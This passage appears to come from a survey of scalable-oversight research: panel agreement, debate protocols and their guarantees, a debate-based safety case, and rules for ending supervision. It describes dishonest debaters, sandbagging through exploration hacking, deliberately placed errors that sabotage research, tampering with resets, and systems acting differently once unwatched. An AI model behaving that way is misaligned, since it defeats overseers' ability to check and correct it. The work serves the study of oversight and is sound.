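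Most of the agreement didn't depend on good arguments. On a matched set of 280 pieces of code, asking the models to look again without seeing any other views produced 80% of the rise in unanimity. Showing them the real verdicts without the reasoning produced 91.5%. In another test, the models saw random verdicts with stock explanations, and almost 90% of changed votes moved towards the random majority.

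*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in groups of three copies of the same model, for three open-weight models of roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters. Three rounds of discussion raised accuracy over the initial majority vote by about one percentage point for two of the models, and by a smaller, inconclusive amount for the third. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after discussion than after the copies spent the same number of rounds thinking alone.

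They also measured how much independent evidence the copies' agreement provides. If ρ is the correlation between whether one copy is right and whether another is, three copies are worth

3/(1 + 2ρ)

independent voters. This equals 3 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. After twelve rounds of discussion on questions they had initially disagreed about, the three copies were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 voters. Copies that thought alone were worth 1.70 to 2.10. A supervisor who saw three copies agree after a long discussion therefore had little more evidence than one copy's answer.

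Agreement may be more useful when the models start with different knowledge and a weak judge must rely on them. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) paired strong models on 620 expert-level questions where one model was right and the other wrong. In each of up to five turns, the models looked for the crux of their disagreement, and each could keep its answer or adopt the other's. The discussion ended when they agreed, which happened at least 96% of the time.

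A weaker model then judged the answer and was right 62.1% of the time on average, compared with 49.2% after a debate in which neither side could change its position and 19.6% without help. The judge accepted 605 of the 607 agreed answers, so it added almost nothing. More than a third of the agreed answers were wrong, and Jiang and colleagues call these wrong agreements "agreement traps". Always trusting the stronger model of each pair would have given the right answer 64.6% of the time without any discussion, though a supervisor may not know which model is stronger.

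Shu's experiment suggests consulting outside evidence before the models reconsider. He replaced one panel member's vote with the result of running the code on a fifth of the tests, trying each of the seven members in turn. When he did this with the blind votes, the verdict changed in 8 of 2,037 trials. All eight changes were corrections, but they involved only two pieces of code. After one round of discussion, the same test results changed no verdicts, because replacing one vote can overturn only a 4–3 majority, and the test results agreed with the majority in the two 4–3 votes that remained.

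## Training AI systems by debate

In debate, two models compete, whereas the models in Shu's panels all tried to give the right answer. The prover defends an answer, the challenger looks for flaws in it, and a person judges which of them is right. Training rewards each model for winning. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who proposed this method in 2018, hoped that honesty would be the winning strategy because the opponent could expose a lie.

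Debates about hard questions are usually recursive. The prover supports its answer with several sub-claims, the challenger disputes one of them, the prover supports that one with smaller sub-claims, and this continues until a person can easily judge the remaining dispute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prover that has written a large change to a program. The challenger says that one function returns the wrong value. The prover traces the function step by step, the challenger disputes a step that calls a library, and the prover cites the library's documentation. The challenger replies that the installed version differs from the documentation. The judge then only has to check which version is installed.

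### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A recursive debate follows one path through a large tree of possible arguments. One path is enough to expose a lie if the challenger can identify which sub-claim is false. The original theory assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, which could always identify it.

Real debaters may not be able to find the false step in an argument, even when they know its conclusion is false. Suppose they debate whether a number is prime, and it is the product of two different 300-digit primes. Both debaters can quickly show with a standard test that it isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest prover says that the number is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten sub-claims is false, but neither debater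 knows which, so the challenger has to guess. The prover then divides the chosen range into ten again, and the challenger guesses again. After about 300 rounds, the chance that the challenger has picked the false sub-claim every time is roughly 1 in 10^300.

An obfuscated argument has a flaw that neither side can find, though both may know it exists. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after such arguments had appeared unplanned in debate experiments. In May 2025, UK AISI's alignment team wrote that theory predicts debate won't converge to approximate honesty while this problem remains unsolved, because being honest can be far harder than deceiving.

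One solution is to make the prover write out the whole argument, down to steps that a person can judge. This removes the advantage of recursion, which is that nobody has to write or read most of the argument.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution, prover-estimator debate, gives the challenger an easier task. The challenger, called the estimator, estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then chooses the next sub-claim to debate and says whether the estimate for it is too high or too low. In the next round, the prover earns a reward if the estimator's new probabilities are inconsistent with its earlier estimate in the direction the prover predicted. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces the new probabilities.

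In the prime number example, the estimator can assign each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true, because exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and each is equally likely to be the one. The prover can't locate the factor either, so it will probably choose a true sub-claim, for which the estimate is only 10 percentage points too low. If the prover uses the same kind of argument in the next round, the error falls to about 1 point. The prover's reward depends on the size of the error, so it gains very little from obfuscation.

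The same method could let a dishonest estimator defeat a correct argument. Suppose an honest prover's argument has 100 steps, all true and all necessary. The estimator claims that exactly one step is false and that it could be any of them. The estimator therefore gives each step a 99% chance of being true, and the conclusion no chance. The estimate for each step is only 1 percentage point too low, and the prover can only point to errors of that size.

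Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever the probability of each sub-claim is wrong by at most ε, the probability of the conclusion is wrong by at most ρ × ε. The argument with 100 necessary steps has ρ = 100. If the conclusion depends on a majority vote of many studies, and two-thirds of them support it, ρ is about 4. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. This doesn't lead it to accept false answers, but makes it less useful for questions with only unstable arguments, such as many in mathematics. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean and debate the rest.

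The paper's first version, from 2025, had an error in its main theorem. That version defined stability using the conditional probability of one sub-claim given the others. The corrected version of July 2026 uses the probability of each sub-claim by itself. The difference matters when the estimator's probabilities for the sub-claims depend on each other, as in the argument with 100 steps. Each step is 99% likely by itself, but if the first 99 are true, the last must be false.

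The corrected theorem still guarantees correct answers only on average over a set of questions, not on each question. The bound on the estimator's computation also grows with 8^q, where q is the number of sub-claims in each round. For ten sub-claims, 8^q is about a billion.

### Limiting how sensitive an argument can be

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026), by four of the same authors, presents a protocol without these limitations. Its example is a claim that is true if most of the 99 papers on a subject are correct and support it. The prover says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so the prover must be wrong about at least 17 of its 66. A challenger that picks one of the 66 at random has at least a 17/66 chance, about 26%, of picking a paper the prover is wrong about.

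If the prover instead says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, a single error could change the majority, so the challenger might have to check all 50. The protocol rules out such arguments by limiting their sensitivity. Each sub-claim gets a weight, chosen so that any set of errors large enough to change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights under this condition. With 66 supporting papers, it takes 17 errors to change the conclusion, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17 and the sensitivity is 66/17, just under 4. With 50 supporting papers, the sensitivity is 50. Sensitivity is the same quantity as ρ in the definition of stability.

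The debaters agree in advance on a limit for the sensitivity and on a rule for combining sub-claims, such as a majority vote. Each round then has three steps:

1. The prover breaks its current claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. It loses if these answers don't imply the claim.
2. The challenger calculates the sensitivity. If this is above the limit, the prover loses.
3. The challenger picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and the debate moves on to that sub-claim.

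After the last round, a person judges the remaining sub-claim, and the prover wins if it gave the same answer.

If the prover's current claim is false, the errors in its sub-claims must be enough to change the conclusion, so they have a total weight of at least 1. The challenger therefore picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. The probability that the picks in all d rounds are false answers, which lets the person catch the lie, is at least 1/ρ^d. With a sensitivity of ρ = 4 and three rounds, one run catches a lie with probability at least 1/64. The chance that a lie goes undetected in n runs is at most (63/64)^n, so about 295 runs give a 99% chance of catching it. Each run needs at most one human judgement, while an exhaustive search with 99 sub-claims per round would need 99^3 = 970,299.

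The cost still grows quickly with depth. At ten rounds, 99% probability takes about 4.8 million runs.

The challenger doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false. For a simple rule such as a majority vote, an ordinary program could calculate the weights and act as the challenger. The protocol also handles the obfuscated argument about primes. That argument fails if any one of its ten sub-claims is false, so its sensitivity is 10. With a limit of 4, the prover exceeds the limit and loses in the first round.

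An honest prover wins every run if it can find an argument with low enough sensitivity and answer all the sub-claims. On every question, honesty is therefore each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, for each dishonest prover, some estimator can keep the prover's reward low, but which estimator can do this depends on the prover's strategy.

### Treating human judgement as a black box

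Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. Suppose a checker can see the whole tree of sub-claims and wants to be right with probability at least 1 − ε. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, it needs at least

(1 − 2ε) × ρ^d

human judgements. For 99% reliability with a sensitivity of 4 and three rounds, that is at least 63, compared with about 295 for their protocol.

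The proof spreads the errors as thinly as possible. At each step, one can choose a random set of errors that changes the conclusion but includes any given sub-claim with probability at most 1/ρ. Doing this at every level makes the top claim false, but changes the answer to any given question at the bottom with probability at most 1/ρ^d. A checker that asks m questions therefore has at most an m/ρ^d chance of getting a changed answer. Otherwise, it gets the same answers it would if the claim were true.

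This assumes that the checker can learn about human judgement only by asking for judgements, and that no two branches of the tree end in the same question. Some famous results in complexity theory allow far more efficient checking, but they require the code of the computation, and nobody has such code for human judgement. Li and colleagues think further progress will need some other way to relax the assumption.

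*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) keeps the black box but drops a different assumption, that one of the two debaters is honest. Its checker questions a single model, restores it to a saved state, and asks it something else, so the model can't remember the first question and adapt its second answer to it. In an experiment with a simple image classifier in place of the human judge, the checker needed a median of about 76 judgements for computations that use up to 67 million. The method works only if changing a small fraction of the judgements would leave the result the same, a restriction similar to low sensitivity. It also fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the checker doesn't reset.

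All these protocols treat the judge's answers as correct. If a person misjudged 1% of the final sub-claims at random, an honest prover would have only about a 5% chance of winning 295 runs in a row. The supervisor would then have to compare the prover's loss rate with the expected human error rate, which takes more runs. Systematic errors are worse, because more runs don't reveal them and a dishonest prover can steer the debate towards questions that people get wrong.

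The evidence on real judges is mixed. Jiang and colleagues point out that most of the positive results come from experiments in which the judge couldn't see the reference material. Developers would also need an AI model to imitate the human judge in most training debates, since people can't judge enough of them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports an experiment that took account of what judges believed beforehand. Its main result, stated in the title, is a reason for caution about using a model in place of human judges.

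### What the guarantee says about training

In Li and colleagues' protocol, the supervisor knows in advance how many runs are needed to check any one claim. The 295 runs are enough regardless of how developers trained the prover, and the supervisor rejects the claim if the prover loses even one. The number of runs is a modulus in the same statistical sense as the sample size in a test for rare failures.

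The more ambitious aim of training by debate is to produce a system that answers honestly even when there isn't time to run 295 debates. The theorems show that honesty is the best strategy when the debaters have reached an equilibrium, where neither could do better by playing differently. They don't show that training will find this strategy. Likewise, a model trained by market making may not reach that procedure's equilibrium.

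UK AISI's alignment team calls this kind of result an asymptotic guarantee. Such a guarantee assumes resources including training time, network capacity and good human data. The team wants to combine these guarantees with separate evidence that training converges. It thinks testing current models may be too weak by itself and full formal verification is probably too hard.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that developers can tell from the prover's average reward whether training has succeeded. An honest prover earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1), which is 1/256 with ρ = 4 and three rounds. Against a good enough estimator, a prover that is right on a fraction P of the questions earns at most slightly more than P/256. Developers can therefore conclude from a reward close to 1/256 that the prover is usually right, but only if they already know that the estimator has converged to nearly its best play. If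 the estimator falls short of its best play by just 1/256, the theorem no longer rules out a prover that is always wrong.

### The four claims of a safety case

In a safety case, a developer argues step by step, from evidence, that people can safely use a system for a particular purpose. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show about an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The danger they consider in most detail is sabotage, for example by faking experimental results. The developer has to defend four claims:

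1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a limit, ε, during deployment.
4. The system can't cause an unacceptable outcome with an error rate of ε.

The theorems about protocols, together with evidence about human judges, mainly support the second claim. Even for that claim, the rules of debate leave some gaps. A prover might use a word in different senses in different sub-claims, and a judge who sees only one sub-claim won't notice. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that debaters can answer honestly and still pass on unwanted information through the transcript.

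Buhl and colleagues split the first claim into three parts. They would prove the first part, that an efficient pair of models at equilibrium exists. The second part is that training has reached a local equilibrium, where no small change to either model would help it. Their evidence would be that further training brings diminishing improvement and that the outputs look reasonable. They also need to show the third part, that this local equilibrium is approximately global, meaning that no other way of playing would do much better. A flat reward curve can't establish this, just as a flat stretch in Specker's total is no evidence that the total is close to its limit.

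They think the main danger at this step is exploration hacking, though they call this "mostly a hunch". Reinforcement learning strengthens strategies that the model tries and that earn high rewards, so a model can keep a strategy from being reinforced by never trying it. For example, a challenger might know a counterargument that would expose the prover's lie but never use it. Rewards would then level off as if the debaters had reached equilibrium.

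Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, trained language models to underperform on certain tasks in biosecurity and AI research. These models then resisted reinforcement learning meant to bring out their abilities, while still performing well on related tasks. Leading models that hadn't received this training sometimes reasoned about limiting their own exploration when they had enough information about how developers were training them. The experiments don't show that any model has successfully resisted training without being taught to.

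### Proposed evidence of convergence

To rule out exploration hacking, Buhl and colleagues want exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the debaters aren't passing up high rewards from strategies they haven't tried. They say that nobody yet knows how to obtain these, and suggest six approaches:

| Proposed evidence | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A model that predicts the gains from further exploration | Whether the debaters have exhausted the strategies with high rewards | Whether its predictions hold for strategies nobody has tried |
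| The best of many attempts by a trusted model | A level of performance that the debaters should at least reach | Whether they avoid strategies the trusted model can't find |
| Explanations of the debaters' internal workings | Whether equilibrium or poor exploration is the likelier cause of flat rewards | Whether such explanations are possible for advanced models |
| Analysis of how the debaters' weights would respond to new training data | Whether some extra data would change the reward sharply, a sign of exploration hacking | Whether the analysis covers the data that matters |
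| Experiments on models taught to hack exploration | Whether a countermeasure works on known cases | Whether it works on a model that developed the behaviour by itself |
| Further training of the challenger against a fixed prover | That the challenger had a better strategy, if the prover's reward falls | Whether the challenger is still avoiding strategies, if it doesn't fall |

Comparing the debaters with a trusted model or training the challenger further can prove that the debaters haven't reached equilibrium, but not that they have. Buhl and colleagues count it as evidence against exploration hacking if further training of the challenger doesn't lower the prover's reward. This evidence is weaker if both debaters are versions of the same model, because a challenger that avoided a strategy before may keep avoiding it.

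The two approaches that look inside the debaters could in principle do more, because they don't depend on what the debaters choose to try. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that exploration guarantees will need new methods of this kind. An explanation that only made equilibrium seem more likely than poor exploration would not certify convergence. It would be closer to the levels of Dalrymple and colleagues' verifier scale where nobody knows how much remains to check.

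Even without exploration hacking, training might get stuck at a poor local equilibrium, and Buhl and colleagues have no good evidence against this. It is also unclear whether ordinary training methods can reach equilibrium in a realistic time. There is a proof that this type of equilibrium can be computed quickly, but it only covers games small enough to list every strategy in a table, which isn't possible for neural networks.

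### Errors in chosen places

Even if all of this works, the guarantee allows an error rate of ε. Standard learning theory treats the errors as randomly distributed, but UK AISI's alignment team warns that a sufficiently advanced system might choose where to make them.

Suppose a system takes 10,000 actions while writing a research paper and gets one in 1,000 wrong, which is ten mistakes on average, and that sabotaging the paper requires five particular actions to go wrong. If the mistakes are random and independent, the chance that all five go wrong is 10^−15. If the system can choose which actions to get wrong, it can sabotage the paper with only five of its ten mistakes.

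Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every error does as much harm as possible. In this example, the developer would have to show that the system makes fewer than five mistakes per paper. An average error rate of one in 10,000, or one mistake per paper, is not enough to show this, because a system that makes no mistakes in 99 papers and 100 in the next has the same average. The developer also needs a limit on how many mistakes the system can make in any one paper.

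The sketch has two further safeguards, continued training and a low-stakes setting. During deployment, the developer uses debate to evaluate every answer and action, and regularly retrains the system on the results. This gives a system that behaves well only during training less opportunity to misbehave. It can still do harm before the next update, so it must be deployed only where a few bad actions can do little damage.

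Buhl and colleagues give a formula for the total loss compared with a perfectly aligned system. Let D be the most that one action can cost, k the number of actions between updates, T the total number of actions, and ε′ the error rate that remains at equilibrium. Up to a constant factor, the loss is at most

D × k × √T + D × ε′ × T.

The first term covers mistakes that continued training corrects. It grows more slowly than the number of actions, so its average per action shrinks towards zero. The second term covers mistakes that the debates don't catch, and its average per action doesn't shrink. If one action can cost at most $100 and ε′ is one in 1,000, this term comes to 10 cents per action, however long training continues. That is acceptable in many settings, but not when D is the damage from a catastrophe.

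To keep D small, the system works in a data centre with no outside connection. It might run for 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human work, and send back a single research paper. A separately trained version of the model then debates the paper several times, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes every time. The developer then resets the data centre so that the system can't continue a plan from one paper to the next.

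Buhl and colleagues list several ways this could fail. A paper might mislead its readers through many small choices without containing anything false. The system might tamper with the reset. Copies of it might coordinate without communicating, because they reason the same way. Continued training could make the system more capable, so it needs fewer bad actions to succeed. They conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques.

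### Safety engineers' objections

Developers of aircraft and nuclear plants have used safety cases for decades. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who come from this tradition, argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that AI researchers have adopted the term but left out much of the method. The research they criticise includes Buhl and colleagues' sketch.

Feakins and colleagues' main objection is that AI safety cases tend to justify a system after its developers have built it. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers reduced its dangers at every stage of design, and testing is only one part of the evidence. A proper safety case starts when development does and continues until the system goes out of use. It identifies hazards, shows how the developers removed each one or made it less likely or less severe, and records who accepted the remaining risk. Without this work, they warn, a safety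 case can become a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made.

This objection applies less to the debate sketch than to arguments based only on tests of a finished model, because the sketch's central evidence concerns how developers train the system, and both training and monitoring continue during deployment. But the sketch is far from a full hazard analysis. It identifies three threats but analyses only research sabotage, leaving malicious code and the system's escape from the data centre for separate arguments.

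The engineers' method would also change how a developer deals with the missing evidence of convergence. The sketch depends on its first claim and has no fallback if that claim is false. In a hazard analysis, the developer would list "training has not reached equilibrium" as a hazard, estimate how likely and how harmful it is, and need controls that still work when it happens. The isolated data centre could be one such control, since its lack of an outside connection doesn't depend on the system's honesty. Debates about the finished paper would be a weaker control because they use a model that may have the same fault.

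## Deciding when a learner can lose its teacher

A developer who trains a system under supervision will eventually want to know whether it still needs supervising. Lu studies one simple kind of learner, which learns a yes-or-no rule by asking a teacher who is always right about inputs, and works out exactly when it will answer every future input correctly without the teacher.

### Which answers the learner already has

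Each input has d features, and each feature is 0 or 1. A rule selects some of the features and outputs "yes" if an odd number of the selected ones are 1. The learner can compute the features of any input but doesn't know which ones the rule selects.

Lu's example has three features, the binary digits of a number from 0 to 7. The learner asks about 3, 5 and 6, which are 011, 101 and 110 in binary. Suppose the teacher answers "yes", "yes" and "no". Two rules fit these answers:

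- Select only the last digit.
- Select the first two digits.

The two rules disagree on 1, 2, 4 and 7, which is half of all the inputs. Three well-chosen questions would have left only one rule, but the learner could have worked out the answer for 6 from the answers for 3 and 5. Adding 011 (3) and 101 (5) digit by digit, with 1 + 1 = 0, gives 110 (6), so for every rule in the family, the answer for 6 is "yes" if exactly one of the answers for 3 and 5 is "yes". Asking about 1, 2, 4 or 7 instead of 6 would have settled the rule.

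The span of a set of questions is every string of digits we can make by adding some of the questions together in this way, including the string of zeros. If a new input is in the span, its answer follows from the earlier answers. If it isn't, then by linear algebra some group of features has an even number of 1s in every earlier question and an odd number in the new input. We can take any rule that fits the answers so far, drop the features in this group that it selects, and add the ones it left out. The altered rule gives the same answers to the earlier questions and the opposite answer to the new one. In the example, the group is all three digits.

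The learner has therefore finished exactly when the span of its questions contains every feature string that can occur. If those strings have a span of dimension r, meaning that r of them can generate the rest, then r questions are enough. No learner can always finish with fewer, because there are 2^r different rules and q yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2^q. A learner may guess the right rule earlier, but it passes this test only when the answers it has received rule out every other rule, so passing certifies that it has converged.

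An unfinished learner can also use the span, answering any input inside it with certainty and referring the others to the teacher. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) applies the same test to a traveller who wants the cheapest of three routes. The cost of each road is a weighted sum of three known numbers, but the traveller doesn't know the weights. After one trip along the middle route, a learner that fits plausible weights to the data estimates that the middle route costs 13 and the other two cost 14. It then takes the middle route forever, although the top one costs 12. A learner that checks the span finds that it can't yet work out the cost of one road on the top route, so it tries that route. Such a learner takes a poor route at most as many times as there are weights.

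The order of the questions matters too. Suppose there are 12 features, and 90% of inputs come from a set whose span has dimension six. Six questions from that set can certify the answers to just over 90% of inputs, while six badly chosen ones certify only 1.6%.

Lu lets the learner rewrite how it chooses questions. The protocol accepts a proposed question only if it lies outside the current span, and otherwise takes one from a list supplied in advance. Every call to the teacher therefore adds a dimension to the span, and the learner finishes after at most r calls. An untrusted language model could propose the questions.

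### Six stopping rules

Lu compared six rules for removing the teacher on 600 simulated tasks, 200 each with 8, 12 and 16 features. Some inputs came from the full space of feature strings, and the rest from a restricted set containing a quarter of those strings. The table gives the results when 10% of inputs came from the full space. A label is one answer from the teacher.

| When the learner loses its teacher | Teacher removed, out of 600 | Removed with a true error rate above 2% | Average labels per task |
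|---|---|---|---|
| After d labels | 600 | 392 | 12 |
| After 2d labels | 600 | 203 | 24 |
| When its predictions look stable | 599 | 193 | 27 |
| When it passes statistical validation | 528 | 0 | 1,033 |
| When its labelled inputs happen to span the full space | 456 | 0 | 29 |
| When it has asked about a supplied basis | 600 | 0 | 12 |

The stability rule compares the learner's predictions on 128 unlabelled inputs after every d/2 labels, and removes the teacher once two comparisons in a row show no change. The average error after removal was 1.61%, which matches 193 learners with a 5% error rate and 406 with no errors. The 193 had mastered the restricted set but had not learned something outside it, so they were wrong on half of the inputs from the full space.

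Only 7.5% of inputs fell outside the restricted set, because a quarter of the full-space inputs also belong to it. With 12 features, the two comparisons cover 12 labels, and there is a 39% chance that all 12 are for inputs inside the restricted set. When that happens, a learner that has mastered the restricted set learns nothing new, so its predictions stay the same even though its rule may be wrong.

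Statistical validation tests a fixed version of the learner on 252 fresh labelled inputs and removes the teacher if the learner makes no errors. The learner gets up to eight attempts. A learner with an error rate above 2% has at most a 0.6% chance of passing each attempt, so the chance of wrongly removing the teacher across all eight is at most 5%. This rule removed the teacher in 88% of trials.

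The guarantee covers only the distribution from which the tests were drawn. When Lu reduced the share of full-space inputs to 1%, statistical validation removed the teacher in 91% of trials. The average error afterwards implies that about two-thirds of those learners still had the wrong rule. Their error rate of 0.5% was within the limit, but it would rise to 50% if every deployment input came from the full space.

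Rank completion removes the teacher once the labelled inputs span the full space, and keeps the teacher if this hasn't happened after 4d labels. It removed the teacher in 76% of trials, and guarantees the right answer on every input, however rare. But whether it can remove the teacher depends on which inputs arrive. When only 1% of them came from the full space, it did so in 4.8% of trials.

A supplied basis is a list of d inputs that together span the space. The learner asks about exactly these inputs, so it finished in every trial with the same guarantee as rank completion, using about one-eightieth as many labels as statistical validation. This was possible because someone who already knew the structure of the rule family chose the questions.

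### Stable answers in practice

Apparent stability is a popular stopping signal because it is easy to check and often works. Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker's *A Method for Stopping Active Learning Based on Stabilizing Predictions* (2014) uses it to decide when to stop paying people to label text. The method stops when successive models agree almost perfectly on 2,000 unlabelled examples. Across eleven sets of tasks, it needed an average of 2,152 labels, compared with 28,509 for labelling everything, and the resulting models were about as accurate. Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker acknowledged that the method shows whether predictions have stabilised, but not whether they are correct.

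Developers now use similar rules with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. A program can prompt the model for a provisional answer at regular intervals and stop it when the answer stops changing. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested this on 1,500 runs of one model on maths problems. When three provisional answers in a row first agreed, they were right only 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% for the final answers when the same runs were allowed to finish.

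Many of the early answers were guesses the model made because it had to answer. When Mo and colleagues asked for the answer in two wordings at the same point of an unfinished run, the replies differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of a run and 16% in the final third.

Waiting for more matching answers before stopping helped, but it eliminated most of the token savings. Across two models and three sets of problems, requiring 12 matching answers saved 32% of the tokens, but 10.6% of the stops still returned an answer that the model would have later changed. Of these 216 stops, 155 prevented the model from correcting a wrong answer and 16 prevented it from changing a right one. Requiring 30 matching answers lowered the share of such stops only to 7.2% and reduced the saving to 8%. None of the 3,520 versions of the rule met any of the three standards for accuracy and savings that Mo and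 colleagues had set in advance.

A rule based on the model's confidence in a trial answer met all three, and in one setting it used 28% fewer tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. However, *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that, across five models and five benchmarks, the answer at the first point where high confidence would have stopped a run was wrong 44% of the time. When the stopping signal was three matching answers, the figure was 64%. Both figures include questions the models would have got wrong anyway.

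Answers often settle early. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) finds that models write much of their reasoning after the last change of answer, and that a detector trained on this pattern can save many tokens with little loss of accuracy. *Settle* (2026) reports that in 88% of 500 runs on maths problems, a small model reached a correct answer, typically about a fifth of the way through, and its answer stayed correct to the end. But finding these points required seeing the rest of each run and knowing the correct answers.

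Letting the model finish is not always safer than stopping it early. In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model's later answers were wrong after it had given a correct one. For one open-weight model, the rate was 0.8% on competition maths and 13% on graduate-level science questions. In further tests on selected models, chance variation between answers did not fully explain these reversals. A reasoning model is therefore not guaranteed to be correct even in the limit.

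### Structure that no program can extract

Lu's learner can detect that it has finished because it is given the span of the feature strings that can occur. The span is easy to work out when the features are the digits of a number, but it isn't always easy, because a feature can be the output of any program that always halts.

Suppose the only feature is Pérez-Acle's program that outputs 1 on n if a given machine M halts within n steps, and 0 otherwise. The span has dimension 0 if M never halts and 1 if it does, and the learner needs that many questions. A program that could compute this dimension from the feature's code would therefore decide whether M halts. Lu concludes that no program can extract the span from every feature program, even when there is only one feature.

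The same difficulty affects a learner with a finite list of N candidate rules, each an arbitrary program that always halts. The learner can finish after at most N − 1 questions if it is given a separating set, which is a finite list of inputs that includes, for any two candidates that differ, an input on which they disagree. But no program can produce such a set for every pair of candidates. Suppose one candidate always answers "no" and the other answers "yes" on input n only if a program M halts within n steps. If M halts, the separating set must include an n at least as large as the number of steps M takes. Running M for the largest number of steps in the set would therefore settle whether M ever halts, which no program can do for every M.

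*Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (2025) states the general result that a learner receiving a stream of facts can name the right candidate in a single, final guess exactly when each candidate has a finite set of facts that rules out all the others. Lu's result shows that suitable evidence can exist for every family in a class even though no program can find it for every family.

A program can still approach the span in the limit by collecting the feature strings of more and more inputs. The span grows at most d times, but, as with the halting guess, the program has no general way to detect the last increase. A learner that refers every input outside its span to the teacher will ask at most d questions, but it may never be able to rule out another one. The teacher therefore has to stay available, even if no more questions come.

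A designer can avoid this by choosing features whose span is known, just as an engineer can write programs that are easy to verify. Another solution is a teacher who can judge a whole rule at once. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) studies learners that may ask whether a rule is correct and receive either a "yes" or an input on which the rule fails. After a "yes", the learner can stop, certain that its rule is correct. But Angluin thought it might be unreasonable to expect a human expert to answer such questions correctly, and suggested random tests as a practical substitute, which give the learner a statistical guarantee instead of an exact one.

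### Real teachers and real learners

The completion test works only because Lu's teacher never makes a mistake. If the learner asks d independent questions and the teacher gets one wrong, the learner learns a rule that is wrong on half of all feature strings, and the test still passes. Redundant questions can reveal a mistake, though two mistakes could cancel out. For example, the answers for 3, 5 and 6 cannot all be "yes" under any rule in the family, so three "yes" answers would show that the teacher made a mistake.

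The learner must also know the right family of rules. Suppose the teacher's rule is "yes only if all three digits are 1", which doesn't belong to the family. The learner asks about 1, 2 and 4, which span the whole space, and gets "no" each time. It concludes that the answer is always "no" and passes the completion test, but it is wrong about 7. Nobody has a comparable list of candidate rules for "this action is harmless", so a supervisor couldn't tell which questions would be enough.

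Developers who train language models with a teacher model usually remove it for a different reason: an imperfect teacher can hold the student back. In *Guide, Then Let Go* (2026), students that kept their teacher throughout training levelled off near its success rates of 74%, 59% and 33% in three simulated environments. Students that lost it partway through later exceeded it in all three. *RetireOPD* (2026) removes the teacher when the student has stopped moving closer to it and succeeds often enough compared with the teacher. Both methods can measure success without the teacher because the environment shows whether a task succeeded, but a supervisor who can't judge the results of a task has no such measure.

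Supervision can also become rarer without ending. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) studies an agent that may consult an imperfect mentor at any step. The aim is for the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach the mentor's over time, while the share of steps on which it asks for help falls towards zero. The guarantee is asymptotic, but nobody has to identify the moment when the agent no longer needs help.

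People who use AI agents already relax their supervision as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on an Anthropic study of millions of interactions. Experienced users of the coding agent were less likely to approve each step, but interrupted it more often when something looked unusual. The most trusting users let it work alone for more than forty minutes. These users base their trust on past performance, which is closer to the stability rule than to a completion test.

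Lu's learner also has no aims of its own. After training, it applies the rule that the answers determined, whether or not it is supervised. An AI system might behave differently once it detects that supervision has ended. In Lu's terms, the system's behaviour is the unknown rule and the supervisor is the one asking questions. "Supervision has ended" is then a feature that is 0 in every question the supervisor asks, so the questions never span the space. The supervisor would need either a test that the system cannot distinguish from the actual end of supervision, or evidence from inside the system that its behaviour doesn't depend on this feature.

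## Deciding when to stop computing and act

A supervisor often has to approve or reject a system before the checking procedure has settled on an answer. Researchers in planning and medical decision-making began to study this kind of problem in the 1980s, because a robot or a doctor may have to act before a program has found the best action.

In *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, Dean and Boddy (1988) consider a robot beside a conveyor belt. Objects appear from behind a partition, and the robot must classify each one and react before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly, but a correct answer is useless if it comes too late. Dean and Boddy coined the term "anytime algorithm" for one that gives some answer whenever someone stops it, and whose answers improve in a well-behaved way as it runs. It should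 also be possible to pause and resume the algorithm with almost no overhead.

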